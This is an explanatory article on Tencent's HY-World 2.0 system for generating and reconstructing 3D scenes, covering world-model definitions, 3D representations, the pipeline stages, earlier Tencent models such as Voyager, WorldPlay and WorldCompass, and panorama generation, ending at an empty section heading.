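# HY-World 2.0, Tencent's open model for generating and reconstructing 3D worlds

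## What HY-World 2.0 is and the ideas it rests on

HY-World 2.0 is a set of AI models and algorithms for making three-dimensional scenes, first published by the Chinese technology company Tencent on 16 April 2026. Given a text description or a single image, it invents a scene that a user can walk through. It can also work out the shape of a place from several images or a video of it. In both cases the output is 3D data that game engines and robot simulators can load: a point cloud (coloured points), a mesh (a surface of triangles) or 3D Gaussians (a large collection of soft coloured blobs). The first release contained a technical report, part of the code and the reconstruction model, and Tencent added the other models in May, according to the model card, Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026).

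### What "world model" means here

Tencent calls the system a world model, a loosely defined term. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The term's technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers in that field describe a loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a partial observation of that state. For a robot in a room with a chair, the state includes the chair's position and weight, the observation is a camera image, and a push is an action. A world model in this older sense predicts what the push will do.

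Today, "world model" has a much broader meaning. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, which she co-founded, sorts current systems by the part of the loop they output. Renderers output images, simulators output the state of the world, and planners output actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and proposes separating models that predict the consequences of actions from models that generate realistic images or other sensory data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is stricter and would reserve the term for systems that keep an internal state, model how that state changes, and make testable predictions.

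HY-World 2.0 doesn't fit the strict definition of a world model well, because its scenes are static. If a game character knocks over a chair, the game engine's physics code calculates the fall, not Tencent's models. The Shanghai team makes the same point about Marble, a World Labs product with similar output, arguing that a physics engine can use a mesh in its calculations but the mesh is not a learned model of physical dynamics. HY-World 2.0 is a world model in the looser sense that it produces an environment to explore.

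### Building a scene once, or generating it as the user moves

Within that looser class, *HY-World 2.0* (2026), the technical report from Tencent's HY-World team, distinguishes offline 3D-based models from online video-based ones. An offline model builds the scene once and saves its geometry and colours, so that ordinary graphics software can then draw it from any viewpoint. An online model generates the next stretch of video whenever the user moves or gives a command, without saving a scene. Tencent's HY-World 1.0 and 2.0 are offline models, and HY-World 1.5 is an online one.

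Suppose the user looks at the chair, turns away and turns back. In an offline world, the software draws the same chair again from the file. An online model has to generate the chair again, and whether it matches depends on what the model has stored from earlier frames. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) distinguishes between models that consult a window of past context and models that compress the past into a few variables. Tencent's newer online model, which its Hy Visual Generation Team describes in *Hy-Nomas* (2026), uses a window of past context. It generates video in segments, each conditioned on the current command and on cached results from earlier segments. The model behind HY-World 1.5 also generates video in chunks. Its memory keeps the generation time per chunk constant as the video gets longer, and the examples in *WorldPlay* (2025) include scenes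 that stay consistent between frame 1 and frame 252.

Tencent likens video world models to a movie that vanishes when playback ends. The comparison holds for persistence, since an offline model such as HY-World 2.0 leaves behind a scene that other software can open and edit. But Google's Genie 3 generates its frames in real time in response to the user's input, so CnTechPost's report *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* undersells it when it describes Genie 3 as limited to short videos.

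The two technologies also overlap. *Code World Model* (2026) describes two lines of work on explicit 3D worlds. One expands images or panoramas into connected scenes, and the other generates video and then reconstructs a scene from it. HY-World 2.0 does both in sequence, so it includes a video generator even though it is an offline system.

### How a computer stores a room

Take a room with a white wall, a wooden floor and a red chair, and a photograph of it that is 960 pixels wide and 640 high. A depth map for this photograph is a second image of the same size, which gives the distance from the camera for every pixel. The camera pose is the position and orientation of the camera. With both, plus the properties of the lens, each pixel becomes a point in space:

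P = R · (D · K⁻¹ · [u, v, 1]ᵀ) + t

Here u and v are the pixel's column and row, and D is its depth. The matrix K holds the lens properties, called intrinsics: in this example a focal length of 800 pixels and an image centre at column 480, row 320. R is the camera's rotation and t its position. (The HY-World team folds these two into one matrix.)

Let the pixel at column 680, row 420 show the top edge of the chair's back, at a depth of 4 metres.

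1. The pixel lies 200 columns right of the centre and 100 rows below it. Dividing by 800 gives the direction (0.25, 0.125, 1): for each metre forward, the line of sight drifts 25 centimetres to the right and 12.5 down.
2. Multiplying by the depth gives (1, 0.5, 4). The chair's edge is 1 metre to the right of the camera's axis, half a metre below it and 4 metres ahead. (Depth in this formula counts only the forward distance; the slanting line itself is about 4.15 metres long.)
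3. The camera stands 2 metres east and 3 metres north of a corner of the room, 1.6 metres above the floor, and faces due east. Its "forward" is therefore east and its "right" is south. The point lies 2 + 4 = 6 metres east, 3 − 1 = 2 metres north and 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 metres up.

Repeating this for every pixel produces up to 614,400 coloured points, called a point cloud. The cloud records where surfaces are, but the space between the points is empty, so a viewer close to the chair sees straight through it. A mesh closes the gaps by joining points into triangles. Two triangles are enough for the wall, while the chair may need thousands. Because the triangles form a continuous surface, a program can calculate whether a character's foot has reached the floor. HY-World 2.0 extracts a mesh at the end for this purpose.

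A surface normal is the direction a surface faces at a given point. On the floor it points straight up. A program can compute it from a depth map by converting neighbouring pixels into 3D points, finding the vectors between them in two directions, and taking the cross product, which is the vector at right angles to both. Normals are very sensitive to depth errors. On a wall 4 metres away, neighbouring pixels of the example photograph lie 5 millimetres apart, so a 5-millimetre depth error between two neighbours tilts the computed normal by 45 degrees. Normals are therefore useful for checking whether a depth map describes a smooth wall or a rough one.

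The main output of HY-World 2.0's generation process uses a different format, 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), which represents the scene as many soft ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a colour, an opacity between 0 and 1, and a shape. The shape is given by the matrix R S Sᵀ Rᵀ, where S sets the ellipsoid's size along its three axes and R now stands for the ellipsoid's rotation. A few large, flat Gaussians can cover the white wall, but the weave of the chair's seat needs many small ones.

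To draw a pixel, the software goes through the Gaussians in front of it from near to far and adds up their colours:

c = c₁σ₁T₁ + c₂σ₂T₂ + …, with T₁ = 1 and Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ(1 − σₖ)

Here σₖ is the opacity of Gaussian k at this pixel, cₖ is its colour, and Tₖ is the share of light that the nearer Gaussians let through. If a red Gaussian with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a white one with opacity 0.9, red contributes 0.6 of the final colour and leaves 0.4 for those behind it. White contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which leaves 0.04 for anything farther back. Graphics cards do this simple arithmetic in real time.

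The Gaussians usually come from optimization. The program places one Gaussian at each point of a point cloud, draws the scene from the pose of one of its photographs, compares the drawing with that photograph, adjusts all the values slightly, and repeats. It has to run this whole process separately for each scene. Feed-forward reconstruction avoids the loop by using a network trained on many scenes to predict the geometry from the images in one pass.

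### Why one photograph is not enough

The example assumed a depth of 4 metres, but a photograph doesn't record depth. If a chair twice the size stood twice as far away, the same point on it would be 2 metres to the right, 1 metre down and 8 metres ahead. Dividing by depth gives 2/8 = 0.25 and 1/8 = 0.125, the same direction as before, so the point lands on the same pixel.

A second photograph shows which chair is nearer. If the camera moves 1 metre to the right without turning, the near chair's edge shifts by 200 pixels in the image and the far chair's by only 100. These shifts give the actual distances only if the length of the move is known, because a room twice as large, with a camera that moved 2 metres, would produce the same pair of pictures. This is called scale ambiguity. It can also affect the depth maps inside HY-World 2.0, so the system aligns them with a common reference before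 combining them.

Each pixel records only the first surface along its line of sight, so a photo of a room also lacks the back of a chair, the floor behind it and the wall behind the photographer. Infinitely many rooms could produce the same picture. A network can estimate depth from a single image because it has learned what rooms and chairs usually look like, but no calculation can recover a surface that left no trace in the image.

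Reconstruction recovers the parts of a scene that the images show, and you can check the result against measurements of the real room. Generation invents the parts they don't show, such as the far side of a chair, and you can only ask that these be plausible and consistent with what is visible.

Diffusion transformers generate most of the new content in HY-World 2.0. They work on latents, which are compressed images that a decoder can turn back into full pictures. HY-World's encoder for new views shrinks height and width by a factor of eight, so the photograph of the room becomes a grid of 120 by 80 cells with several numbers in each. *Hy-Nomas* compresses much more, by 32 in height and width and by 4 in time, which suits a model that must produce long video.

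During training, a program adds random noise to the latents of real images or videos, and the network learns to remove it. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text, an image or a camera path. The transformer relates each piece of the latent to the others, which helps the left legs of a chair match the right ones. Because the starting noise is random, a second run can give the chair a different back.

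The HY-World team argues that most earlier systems specialized. Generative systems produced impressive scenes from little input but struggled with accuracy, while reconstruction methods were accurate but could not fill in regions that no image showed. The team credits closed products such as Marble with combining the two earlier. HY-World 2.0 generates a world from text or a single image, and reconstructs one from several images or a video. Generation also depends on reconstruction, because the system first generates extra views and then recovers a 3D scene from them as though they were photographs. Unlike real photographs of a motionless room, generated views may contradict each other. If two of them show different backs for the same chair, no single 3D chair fits both. Much of the system's design deals with this problem.

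### The four stages, and the model that also works alone

| Stage | Component | What happens to the photograph of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama generation | HY-Pano 2.0 | The photograph grows into a panorama, an image covering 360 by 180 degrees around one point, with invented walls behind the camera |
| Trajectory planning | WorldNav | An estimate of the room's shape guides a set of camera paths, for instance around the chair, that avoid obstacles |
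| World expansion | WorldStereo 2.0 | A video diffusion model generates keyframes, widely spaced views along those paths, including the back of the chair |
| World composition | WorldMirror 2.0 and 3DGS optimization | The new views yield depth maps and an enlarged point cloud, then the Gaussians, and finally a mesh |

A text prompt goes through the same steps, except that HY-Pano 2.0 generates the whole panorama from the text. Unlike the other named components, WorldNav is a planning algorithm with hand-written rules. It uses existing models to find objects and estimate depth.

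Someone who has thirty photographs of the real room needs only WorldMirror 2.0, a feed-forward network with about 1.2 billion parameters that can run without the rest of the system. It takes the images, along with camera poses, lens data or depth maps if the user has them, and predicts a point cloud, depth maps, surface normals, the camera parameters and 3D Gaussians in one pass. It can recover the back of the chair if at least one photograph shows it; otherwise the generation stages have to invent it.

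## Tencent's earlier world models

Tencent built both offline and online world models before HY-World 2.0. In June 2025, *Voyager* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2025) presented a video model that extends a scene along a camera path. The technical report *HunyuanWorld 1.0* followed in July and describes a system that turns a panorama into a 3D scene. In December, the company turned to online video with HY-World 1.5. The technical report *HY-World 1.5* describes how the system combines the real-time model WorldPlay with a new training method. *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) set out that method in full two months later.

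### One family under two names

The older models carry the name Hunyuan, Tencent's former brand for its large AI models. Tencent has since shortened the name to HY, according to Toolnavs' *Tencent announced that it will change the name of the large model*. In December 2025, *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (Gülen, 2025) used both "Hunyuan 2.0" and "HY 2.0" for the same product, which is a language model and not HY-World 2.0. In an announcement about its Hy3 model, Tencent (2026) spelled the name "Hy" and explained that it was formerly Tencent Hunyuan.

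Tencent has used both "HunyuanWorld" and "HY-World" as names for its world models. The December release is "HunyuanWorld-1.5" in the news list of Tencent's *HunyuanWorld-Voyager* repository but "HY-World 1.5" in its own technical report, and its code is in a repository called *HY-WorldPlay* (2025). Papers from 2026 use the newer name for earlier models too, so "HY-World 1.0" in the 2.0 report means HunyuanWorld 1.0.

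| Date | Version name | Other names | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (paper) | None | Voyager, HunyuanWorld-Voyager | Extends a scene by generating video with depth |
| 26 July 2025 | HunyuanWorld 1.0 | HY-World 1.0 | Builds a layered 3D scene from a text or an image |
| 22 October 2025 | HunyuanWorld-1.1 | WorldMirror | Reconstructs a scene from images or video |
| 18 December 2025 | HunyuanWorld-1.5 | HY-World 1.5, WorldPlay, HY-WorldPlay | Generates video in response to the user's actions |
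| 16 April 2026 | HY-World 2.0 | HY-World-2.0 | Generates and reconstructs 3D scenes |

### HunyuanWorld 1.0: a panorama cut into layers

Because 3D scenes for training are scarce and images are plentiful, HunyuanWorld 1.0 first generates a panoramic image and then derives the 3D scene from it. Given a photograph, the system estimates the properties of the lens, warps the photo into its place in the panorama, and uses a diffusion transformer to fill in the rest. If the prompt were a caption of the photo that mentioned a statue, the model may add more statues behind the camera. To prevent this, a vision-language model lists the photo's prominent objects as things to avoid and writes a description of the whole imagined surroundings.

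With a panorama alone, a viewer can turn around but not walk. The team borrowed its remedy from human 3D artists, who model the sky, the terrain and the objects separately. In the example room with the red chair, the steps are:

1. The vision-language model decides which objects a user might want to handle. The chair qualifies and the wall doesn't. Two further models locate the chair and trace its outline. The left and right edges of a panorama meet in the real room, so a chair on that seam would appear as two halves. To prevent this, the system extends the image past the seam before it searches.
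2. The system erases the chair and paints in the floor and wall behind it. For this the team fine-tuned its panorama model on examples that pair a panorama containing an object with the same panorama without it.
3. A depth model estimates distances for the original panorama and again for the emptied room. The system aligns the second depth map with the first where they overlap, since otherwise the chair could float above the floor or sink into it. In an outdoor scene, the sky gets a constant depth slightly beyond everything else.
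4. The system lays a grid of triangles over each layer and pushes every corner out to its depth, like a sheet draped over furniture. For the chair, it can instead insert a complete object from one of Tencent's image-to-3D models.

The chair is now a separate mesh, so a user can move, turn or resize it, and the floor continues underneath. The meshes are large, but the team compressed them by 80% for offline use and 90% for the web.

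The view range stays small because every layer still starts from a single viewpoint. A draped chair is only a shell of the side that faced the camera. Inserting a complete object fixes the chair but doesn't supply the corridor behind an open door. Triangles stretch between neighbouring pixels at very different depths, and *HY-World 2.0* treats these sharp, stretched triangles as a sign of missing areas. Surfaces also look less detailed as the viewer approaches them. When a viewer moves from 4 metres to 1 metre from a wall, each pixel of the panorama looks four times as wide. The 1.0 report describes hidden areas and limited exploration range as remaining problems and uses Voyager to address them.

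The published tests barely measure this weakness. For scenes generated from an image, the team rendered seven views at compass angles from 0 to 90 degrees and compared them with views from WonderJourney and DimensionX. On BRISQUE, an automatic score for visible distortion where lower is better, HunyuanWorld 1.0 scored 36.2 and DimensionX, the runner-up, scored 45.2. HunyuanWorld's views also resembled the input image slightly more (84.5 against 83.3 on a similarity score). For scenes generated from text, its lead in BRISQUE was much smaller, at 34.6 against 35.3 for LayerPano3D. These results support the claim that the scenes look good to someone turning around in them, but they are weak evidence of how the scenes look to someone walking through them.

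### Voyager: colour and depth along a path

Voyager takes one image and a camera path from the user and generates what the moving camera would see. Huang and colleagues adapted Tencent's video model HunyuanVideo to produce a depth map with every frame.

A depth model first estimates distances in the image, and the program uses them to turn the pixels into a point cloud, which the team calls the world cache. The program then draws these points from the next camera poses, producing an image and a depth map for each. The parts of the room already seen are in the right place, but there are holes where the camera now looks past the chair at an unseen stretch of floor. The video model fills the holes in the images and depth maps, and the program adds the new pixels to the cache at their new depths. The next stretch of video starts from this larger cache.

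The incomplete depth map helps because colours drawn from a point cloud often look wrong where objects overlap in complicated ways, while the depth map still records which surface is in front. The network stacks the colour frame above the depth map in one tall image, with a placeholder row between them, so the transformer can relate an object's outline in one to its outline in the other.

Huang and colleagues tested this design on WorldScore, a benchmark whose 2,000 static examples each pair an image with a camera path. A version that used colour alone scored 74.98 for camera control and 68.86 for 3D consistency. Adding depth raised these scores to 85.04 and 78.58. The full model, which also feeds the incomplete images into every block of the transformer, reached 85.95 and 81.56.

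A cache that kept every pixel of every frame would soon hold millions of points, many of them duplicates. Voyager adds a point only if it fills a hole in the current view or if the existing points there belong to a surface facing away from the camera. The second rule applies when, for example, the camera moves behind a chair. The cached points from the chair's front fall on the same pixels, so a simple check for holes would leave out the back. Voyager detects this case by comparing the surface normals with the viewing direction, and adds the back of the chair to the cache. These rules cut the number of stored points by about 40%.

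The cache keeps shapes in place, but two separately generated clips can still differ in colour. Voyager therefore makes each clip overlap the previous one by half and generates the overlapping part starting from the existing frames. It then averages the two versions of the overlap, adds a little noise, and denoises the result.

The training data needed the same processing as the input image, because most video has no depth or camera poses. The team collected more than 100,000 clips, mainly of homes for sale, and labelled them automatically. One model estimated camera poses and rough depth, a second refined the depth, and a third estimated the scale in metres, which is ambiguous in ordinary video.

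On 150 clips of real homes, Voyager's frames were closer to the true ones than those of four other open models. Its PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel agreement in decibels where higher is better, was 18.75, a modest lead over the runner-up, FlexWorld, at 18.28. A score of 18.75 still corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the brightness range, though some error is unavoidable because a model has to guess what unseen rooms look like. The more telling result is that Voyager's own depth improved 3D reconstruction. When Huang and colleagues built 3D Gaussians from the generated videos, Voyager's scored 18.04 with its own depth and 17.74 with geometry from a separate reconstruction model.

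Voyager also had the highest WorldScore average of the seven systems compared, at 77.62. WonderWorld, which builds 3D scenes directly, averaged 72.69 but scored higher than Voyager on camera control (92.98) and 3D consistency (86.87), so Voyager's lead came from other parts of the benchmark, such as visual quality and consistent style.

The long-range example in the paper joins only three clips, far short of the "infinite" exploration that Huang and colleagues say the method supports. Storing generated depth is also risky, because an error in the cache affects every later view that includes it. *WorldPlay* criticizes two other systems with explicit 3D stores, Gen3C and VMem, for a similar dependence on accurate depth.

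### WorldPlay: real-time video with a memory

HY-World 1.5 addresses other complaints about 1.0, that it has a lengthy offline generation process and lacks real-time interaction. WorldPlay generates video in chunks of 16 frames, or two-thirds of a second at 24 frames per second, and uses its own earlier frames as memory.

The user steers WorldPlay with keyboard and mouse, and the model represents each command as both a key press and a camera pose. A key press such as "forward" works in a small room or a wide valley, but doesn't record exactly where the camera went. A camera pose does record this, but training on poses alone is unstable because scenes differ in scale. In the team's test, the error in camera position was 0.615 with keys alone, 0.287 with poses alone and 0.113 with both.

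The recorded poses also make the memory searchable. For each new chunk, the model uses the three most recent chunks, which keep the motion smooth, and one older chunk whose camera was nearby and pointed at the same part of the scene. It also keeps the first chunk. If the user looks at the red chair, moves away for 20 seconds and returns, the model generates about 30 chunks in between, but the search can still find the old view of the chair.

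A transformer labels each piece of video with its position in time, and pieces with distant labels have less influence. After finding the old chunk, WorldPlay therefore relabels it as though it were recent, a step the team calls temporal reframing. In a test where the camera travels out and back along the same path, this raised PSNR, which measures how closely the return frames match the outbound ones, from 14.03 to 16.27.

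At that point the model was still too slow, because it needed 100 network passes per chunk. The usual remedy is distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to match a slow "teacher". Here the teacher processes a whole clip at once, while the student uses only the past. An ordinary teacher also has no memory of earlier scenes, so a student trained to match it would learn to ignore its own memory. The team's solution, context forcing, gives the teacher the same remembered chunks as the student, except those the student has just generated. The student then needs only four passes. Its PSNR on the out-and-back test was 18.94, close to the teacher's 19.31 and well above its own 16.27 before distillation.

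Further engineering raised the speed from 2.8 to 24 frames per second at 720p. Dividing the transformer's work among processors and using less precise numbers raised it to only 3.8. Doing the same for the decoder brought it to 16, and sending out frames as soon as they were ready accounted for the rest. The reported speed requires eight Nvidia H800 data-centre processors, so "real-time" here means on a server, not on a home computer.

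WorldPlay's gains over other models are largest in long videos. In clips of 61 frames, its PSNR of 21.92 is only slightly higher than Gen3C's 21.68, and Gen3C follows rotations more accurately. On the out-and-back test, with at least 250 frames, WorldPlay scores 18.94 and Gen3C 15.37. WorldPlay also had the smallest errors in camera position and rotation, so it didn't get its high score by hardly moving the camera, as a model could on this test.

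The model generates videos of about 30 seconds, and the team describes generating minutes or hours of video as an open challenge. Errors still accumulate, and the memory search can fail around obstacles because it compares cameras' fields of view without checking for walls. It can therefore match two cameras that point at the same spot from opposite sides of a wall, even though only one of them can see it.

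### WorldCompass: rewarding the model for obeying

WorldPlay learned from video what usually happens after a command, but its training did not directly penalize incorrect responses. It follows single commands reasonably well. When Wang and colleagues combined several, such as moving forward and left while turning, the camera moved correctly only about 20% of the time. Their method, WorldCompass, applies reinforcement learning to the already trained model.

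The model generates several versions of a video, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Scoring whole videos works badly because one overall score doesn't show which command the model missed. WorldCompass instead generates the opening of the video once and then 16 versions of the next clip. For the last clip of a 16-clip video, the model generates 31 clips instead of the 256 needed for 16 full videos.

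Each version gets two scores. For obedience, a 3D reconstruction model estimates how the camera moved, and a program compares that with the command. Because of scale ambiguity, the program tries five distance thresholds and accepts a match at any of them. For appearance, a model trained on human preferences rates the frames. The program expresses both scores as standard deviations above or below the group's average, a₁ for obedience and a₂ for appearance, and combines them:

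r = ½ + ½ · clip((⅔a₁ + ⅓a₂) / 2, −1, 1)

"Clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1, so r lies between 0 and 1. A version that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in obedience and average in appearance gets r = 0.75.

The training loss then uses r to decide how far to move and in which direction. Let v_old be what the old model predicts during denoising, and v* the prediction that would lead to this particular version. With the settings in the paper, the loss for a single version is smallest when the new prediction is

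v = v_old + (2r − 1)(v* − v_old)

At r = 0.75 the model moves halfway towards the version. At r = 0.5 it stays where it is, and at r = 0.25 it moves the same distance away. In practice, each update is small and averages over many versions, using only the three best and three worst of each group.

Training took three days on 64 Nvidia H20 processors. In 381-frame videos (about 16 seconds), accuracy rose from 19.7% to 54.8% on combined commands and from 64.3% to 76.6% on single commands. The smaller of the two WorldPlay versions tested improved less, reaching 42.9% on combined commands. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors at this level to delays when the command changes.

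Both rewards were necessary. With the obedience score alone, accuracy on combined commands reached only 36.4% and picture quality collapsed. Training on just the appearance score reduced accuracy to 11.5%, because the model learned to produce attractive videos in which almost nothing moved. Scoring whole videos also made obedience worse than it was with no extra training, at 12.5%.

The evaluation measures the same two qualities that the training rewarded, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the scoring models favor. The jump from 20% to 55% is probably too large for this to explain all of it, and the example videos also show the camera following commands better. Neither score measures whether the chair is still the same when the user returns, which is a larger gap. Wang and colleagues say that reliable measures of visual drift and spatial memory are lacking and that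 large-scale training without them degrades long videos, so they kept the training short and cautious.

### What version 2.0 kept

HY-World 2.0 goes back to saving a scene as 3D data. Like 1.0, it starts from a panorama, and it reuses 1.0's procedure for collecting training panoramas, with a larger and more varied set of images. It also builds a panoramic mesh as 1.0 did, but at a lower resolution, and uses it to plan camera paths that avoid collisions. HY-World 1.0 used object recognition to separate objects, such as a chair, from the rest of the scene, and 2.0 also uses it to find objects for the camera to circle.

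HY-World 2.0 drops version 1.0's method of warping a photograph into the panorama. Warping requires the photograph's focal length, which is often unknown or wrong, and errors distort the result. The new panorama model instead learns from data where to place the photograph.

Like Voyager, HY-World 2.0 uses video generation to create new views, although the direct predecessor of its expansion model is another Tencent system, WorldStereo. In the *HY-World 2.0* model card, Tencent recommends WorldStereo and WorldMirror as background reading. Both Voyager and 2.0 carry a point cloud of the known scene into the expansion stage. But 2.0 generates separate keyframes instead of continuous video, to get sharper images, and then recovers their geometry with WorldMirror 2.0. Huang and colleagues designed Voyager to avoid that later step, which they considered slow and prone to geometric errors.

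WorldPlay's team had already tried the newer order of work, generating videos first and then feeding them to the first WorldMirror to obtain point clouds. HY-World 2.0's expansion model is trained in the same sequence as WorldPlay, with camera control first, then memory, then fast generation. Tencent kept real-time interaction in its online models, most recently Hy-Nomas.

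## Making a full panorama from a text or a photograph

HY-World 2.0 starts by turning its input into a panorama. The example photograph of the room with the red chair is 960 by 640 pixels with a focal length of 800 pixels, so it spans about 62 degrees from left to right and 44 from top to bottom. That is about 6% of all the directions around the camera. The panorama model, HY-Pano 2.0, has to generate the other 94%, or the whole panorama if the input is a text prompt.

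### How a flat image holds every direction

HY-Pano 2.0 produces an equirectangular image, which is twice as wide as it is high. Its columns stand for longitude and its rows for latitude, as Zuo, Cao and colleagues explain in *Squaring-the-Sphere* (2026), so it works like a simple world map. In an image W pixels wide and H high, the pixel at column u and row v shows what lies at

θ = 360° · (u/W − ½) and φ = 180° · (½ − v/H)

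where θ is the angle to the right of straight ahead and φ is the angle above the horizon. As a direction in space (right, down, forward), this is

d = (cos φ sin θ, −sin φ, cos φ cos θ)

For the pixel at column 1,104, row 551 of a 2,048 by 1,024 panorama, the formulas give θ = 14.1° and φ = −6.9°, so the direction is (0.241, 0.119, 0.963). Dividing by the last number gives (0.25, 0.12, 1), which is almost exactly the direction of the chair's top edge in the earlier example. The formulas contain no focal length because every panorama covers the same 360 by 180 degrees.

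Column 0 lies at −180° and column 2,047 at 179.8°. These directions are less than a fifth of a degree apart in the room but at opposite edges of the image. A shelf that crosses the wall behind the camera therefore has to have the same height and colour at both edges. Otherwise, anyone who turns around sees a vertical seam in the wall.

The format also stretches the ceiling and the floor. Every row has 2,048 pixels, but the circle each row covers shrinks towards the top and bottom of the image. At 60 degrees above the horizon, the image is stretched sideways by a factor of 1/cos 60° = 2, and at 80 degrees by almost 6. The top row shows a single point of the ceiling 2,048 times. Zuo and colleagues point out that image generators are trained on ordinary photographs, which lack this stretching, so they have difficulty producing correct shapes near the top and bottom.

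The HY-World team describes a fix for the edges but not for the stretching. A common alternative to the equirectangular format is the cubemap, which projects the surroundings onto the six faces of a cube. It avoids the stretching but tends to show seams between the faces. Zuo and colleagues, who also work at Tencent, arrange the faces in a layout called CubeAtlas. It puts the four side faces in a row and places the adjoining halves of the ceiling and floor above and below each one, turned to fit. The canvas is no larger than an equirectangular one, and they report better quality with less computation.

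### Placing the photograph

HunyuanWorld 1.0 used geometry to put the photograph into the panorama. For a direction d, the matching column of the example photograph is

480 + f · (d_right / d_forward)

where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is really 800 but the program assumes 1,200. The photograph then fills 44 degrees of the panorama instead of 62, and the chair's edge moves from 14 degrees right of centre to 9.5. The model has to continue a room that is drawn at the wrong scale, and straight lines no longer run on correctly at the photograph's border. For a painting, there is no correct focal length at all.

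HY-Pano 2.0, as *HY-World 2.0* describes it, drops the formula. The model splits the photograph's latent into pieces called tokens and joins them in one sequence with the panorama's tokens, which start out as pure noise. A multi-modal diffusion transformer, which handles text and images together, processes the sequence. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others:

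yᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + …

Here vⱼ is the content of token j, and the weights wᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, depend on how well tokens i and j match. For a panorama token where the chair belongs, the model can learn to put most of the weight on the photograph's tokens that show the chair. For a token on the wall behind the camera, it can use the colour of the visible walls.

Hong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Zero to Four Views*, describe a similar model in more detail. They started from FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator with 12 billion parameters. One of its tokens covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a panorama of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels becomes 8,192 tokens, and the example photograph would add 2,400. To make a training example, a program cuts an ordinary view out of a real panorama and then mixes noise into the panorama's latent P:

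z = (1 − t) · P + t · ε

where ε is random noise and t, between 0 and 1, sets its share. The network sees this mixture next to the clean tokens of the view, and the training scores it only on how well it recovers the panorama.

This approach doesn't determine which way the panorama faces. Tilting the camera changes how the photograph looks, so the network can correct for it. But turning the camera around the vertical axis only shifts the panorama sideways, and as Hong and colleagues observe, nothing in the photograph reveals that shift. They left the photograph's view at the centre of the panorama in a small share of their training examples so that the model would put it there by default, and they offer a variant in which the user sets the direction. The direction should matter little for building a 3D scene, because a shifted panorama still shows the same surroundings.

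In January, three months before HY-World 2.0, *360Anything* (2026) presented a method that also works without lens data. Zuo and colleagues put the two methods in the same class.

### Closing the seam

The transformer isn't built to treat the left and right edges of a panorama as adjacent, so the HY-World team repairs the seam in two steps. The first, circular padding, copies the first few columns of the latent past its right edge and the last few past its left edge. Each edge then has its true neighbour beside it while the network removes noise, so the network can continue an object such as a shelf across the seam.

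The second step, pixel blending, comes after the decoder has turned the padded latent into an image. If the padding was four columns wide and each column decodes to eight pixels, a strip of 32 pixels now exists twice: once at the left edge (L) and once as the continuation of the right edge (R). The program fades from one to the other. For pixel j of the strip, counted from the left edge, the blend is

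(1 − j/32) · R(j) + (j/32) · L(j)

Say the wall has a brightness of 200 in R and 180 in L. The first column gets 200, which continues the right edge exactly. The middle of the strip gets 190, and by its end the brightness is 180. A sudden jump becomes a gradual change over about six degrees. (The widths here are only for illustration.)

Blending can hide a difference in brightness between the two versions, but not a difference in content. If a door frame appears in only one of them, it comes out half-transparent. The padding therefore has to make the two versions nearly alike before the program blends them.

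Other teams also address the seam in the training data. Zuo and colleagues copy a strip from the left edge of each training panorama to its right edge before encoding it, so that the image continues across the seam. Hong and colleagues attribute a similar circular encoding to *360Anything*.

### What the model learned from

Panoramas are much scarcer than ordinary photographs, so the HY-World team combined real ones with scenes rendered in Unreal Engine and similar software. The model learns natural light and texture from the real panoramas, while the rendered scenes add imaginative settings that nobody could photograph. Most real panoramas are stitched together from several shots, and the tripod is often visible. The team removed panoramas with visible stitching errors or camera equipment, because a model trained on them would learn to reproduce these flaws.

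The team calls its collection of real panoramas massive but gives no number. For comparison, Hong and colleagues used 97,190 panoramas from four sources, about two thirds of them from Structured3D. They report that Structured3D made up around 90% of the data for *360Anything*.

A network trained only to remove noise from real panoramas is never scored on the panoramas it generates. Hong and colleagues address this with a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning, as WorldCompass does for video. A vision-language model compares eight panoramas generated from the same input, two at a time, using only the area around the invented parts. The researchers didn't compare the results with the real panorama, since it shows only one of the many rooms that could be behind the camera. The second stage improved results for every number of input photographs they tried. The published description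 of HY-Pano 2.0 includes no such stage.

### Two versions of very different size

Tencent released HY-Pano 2.0 on 11 May 2026 in two versions. The *HY-World 2.0* model card lists HY-Pano-2 with about 80 billion parameters and HY-Pano-2-Qwen with about 425 million. Both accept text or an image. The card doesn't name the model that either version builds on.

HY-Pano-2 is probably adapted from HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent's open image generator. Like HY-Pano-2, HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Tencent open sources HunyuanImage 3.0, an 80B multimodal image generation model* (2025), and the model card lists HunyuanImage in its acknowledgements. At two bytes per parameter, HY-Pano-2's weights alone take up about 160 gigabytes.

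HY-Pano-2-Qwen is probably not a complete image generator, since 425 million parameters is less than a twentieth of the size of FLUX.1-dev. The name suggests an add-on for an image model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A common type of add-on is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is a 3,072 by 3,072 table of numbers, it has 9.4 million entries. B can be 3,072 by 32 and A 32 by 3,072, which together have fewer than 200,000 entries, or about 2% as many. Tencent's earlier text-to-panorama model, in the *HunyuanWorld-1* repository, is a 478-megabyte LoRA file, and the open version of *HunyuanWorld 1.0* builds on Flux. If HY-Pano-2-Qwen works the same way, the small number understates what the user has to load, which includes the full Qwen model with its billions of parameters.

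### How good the panoramas are

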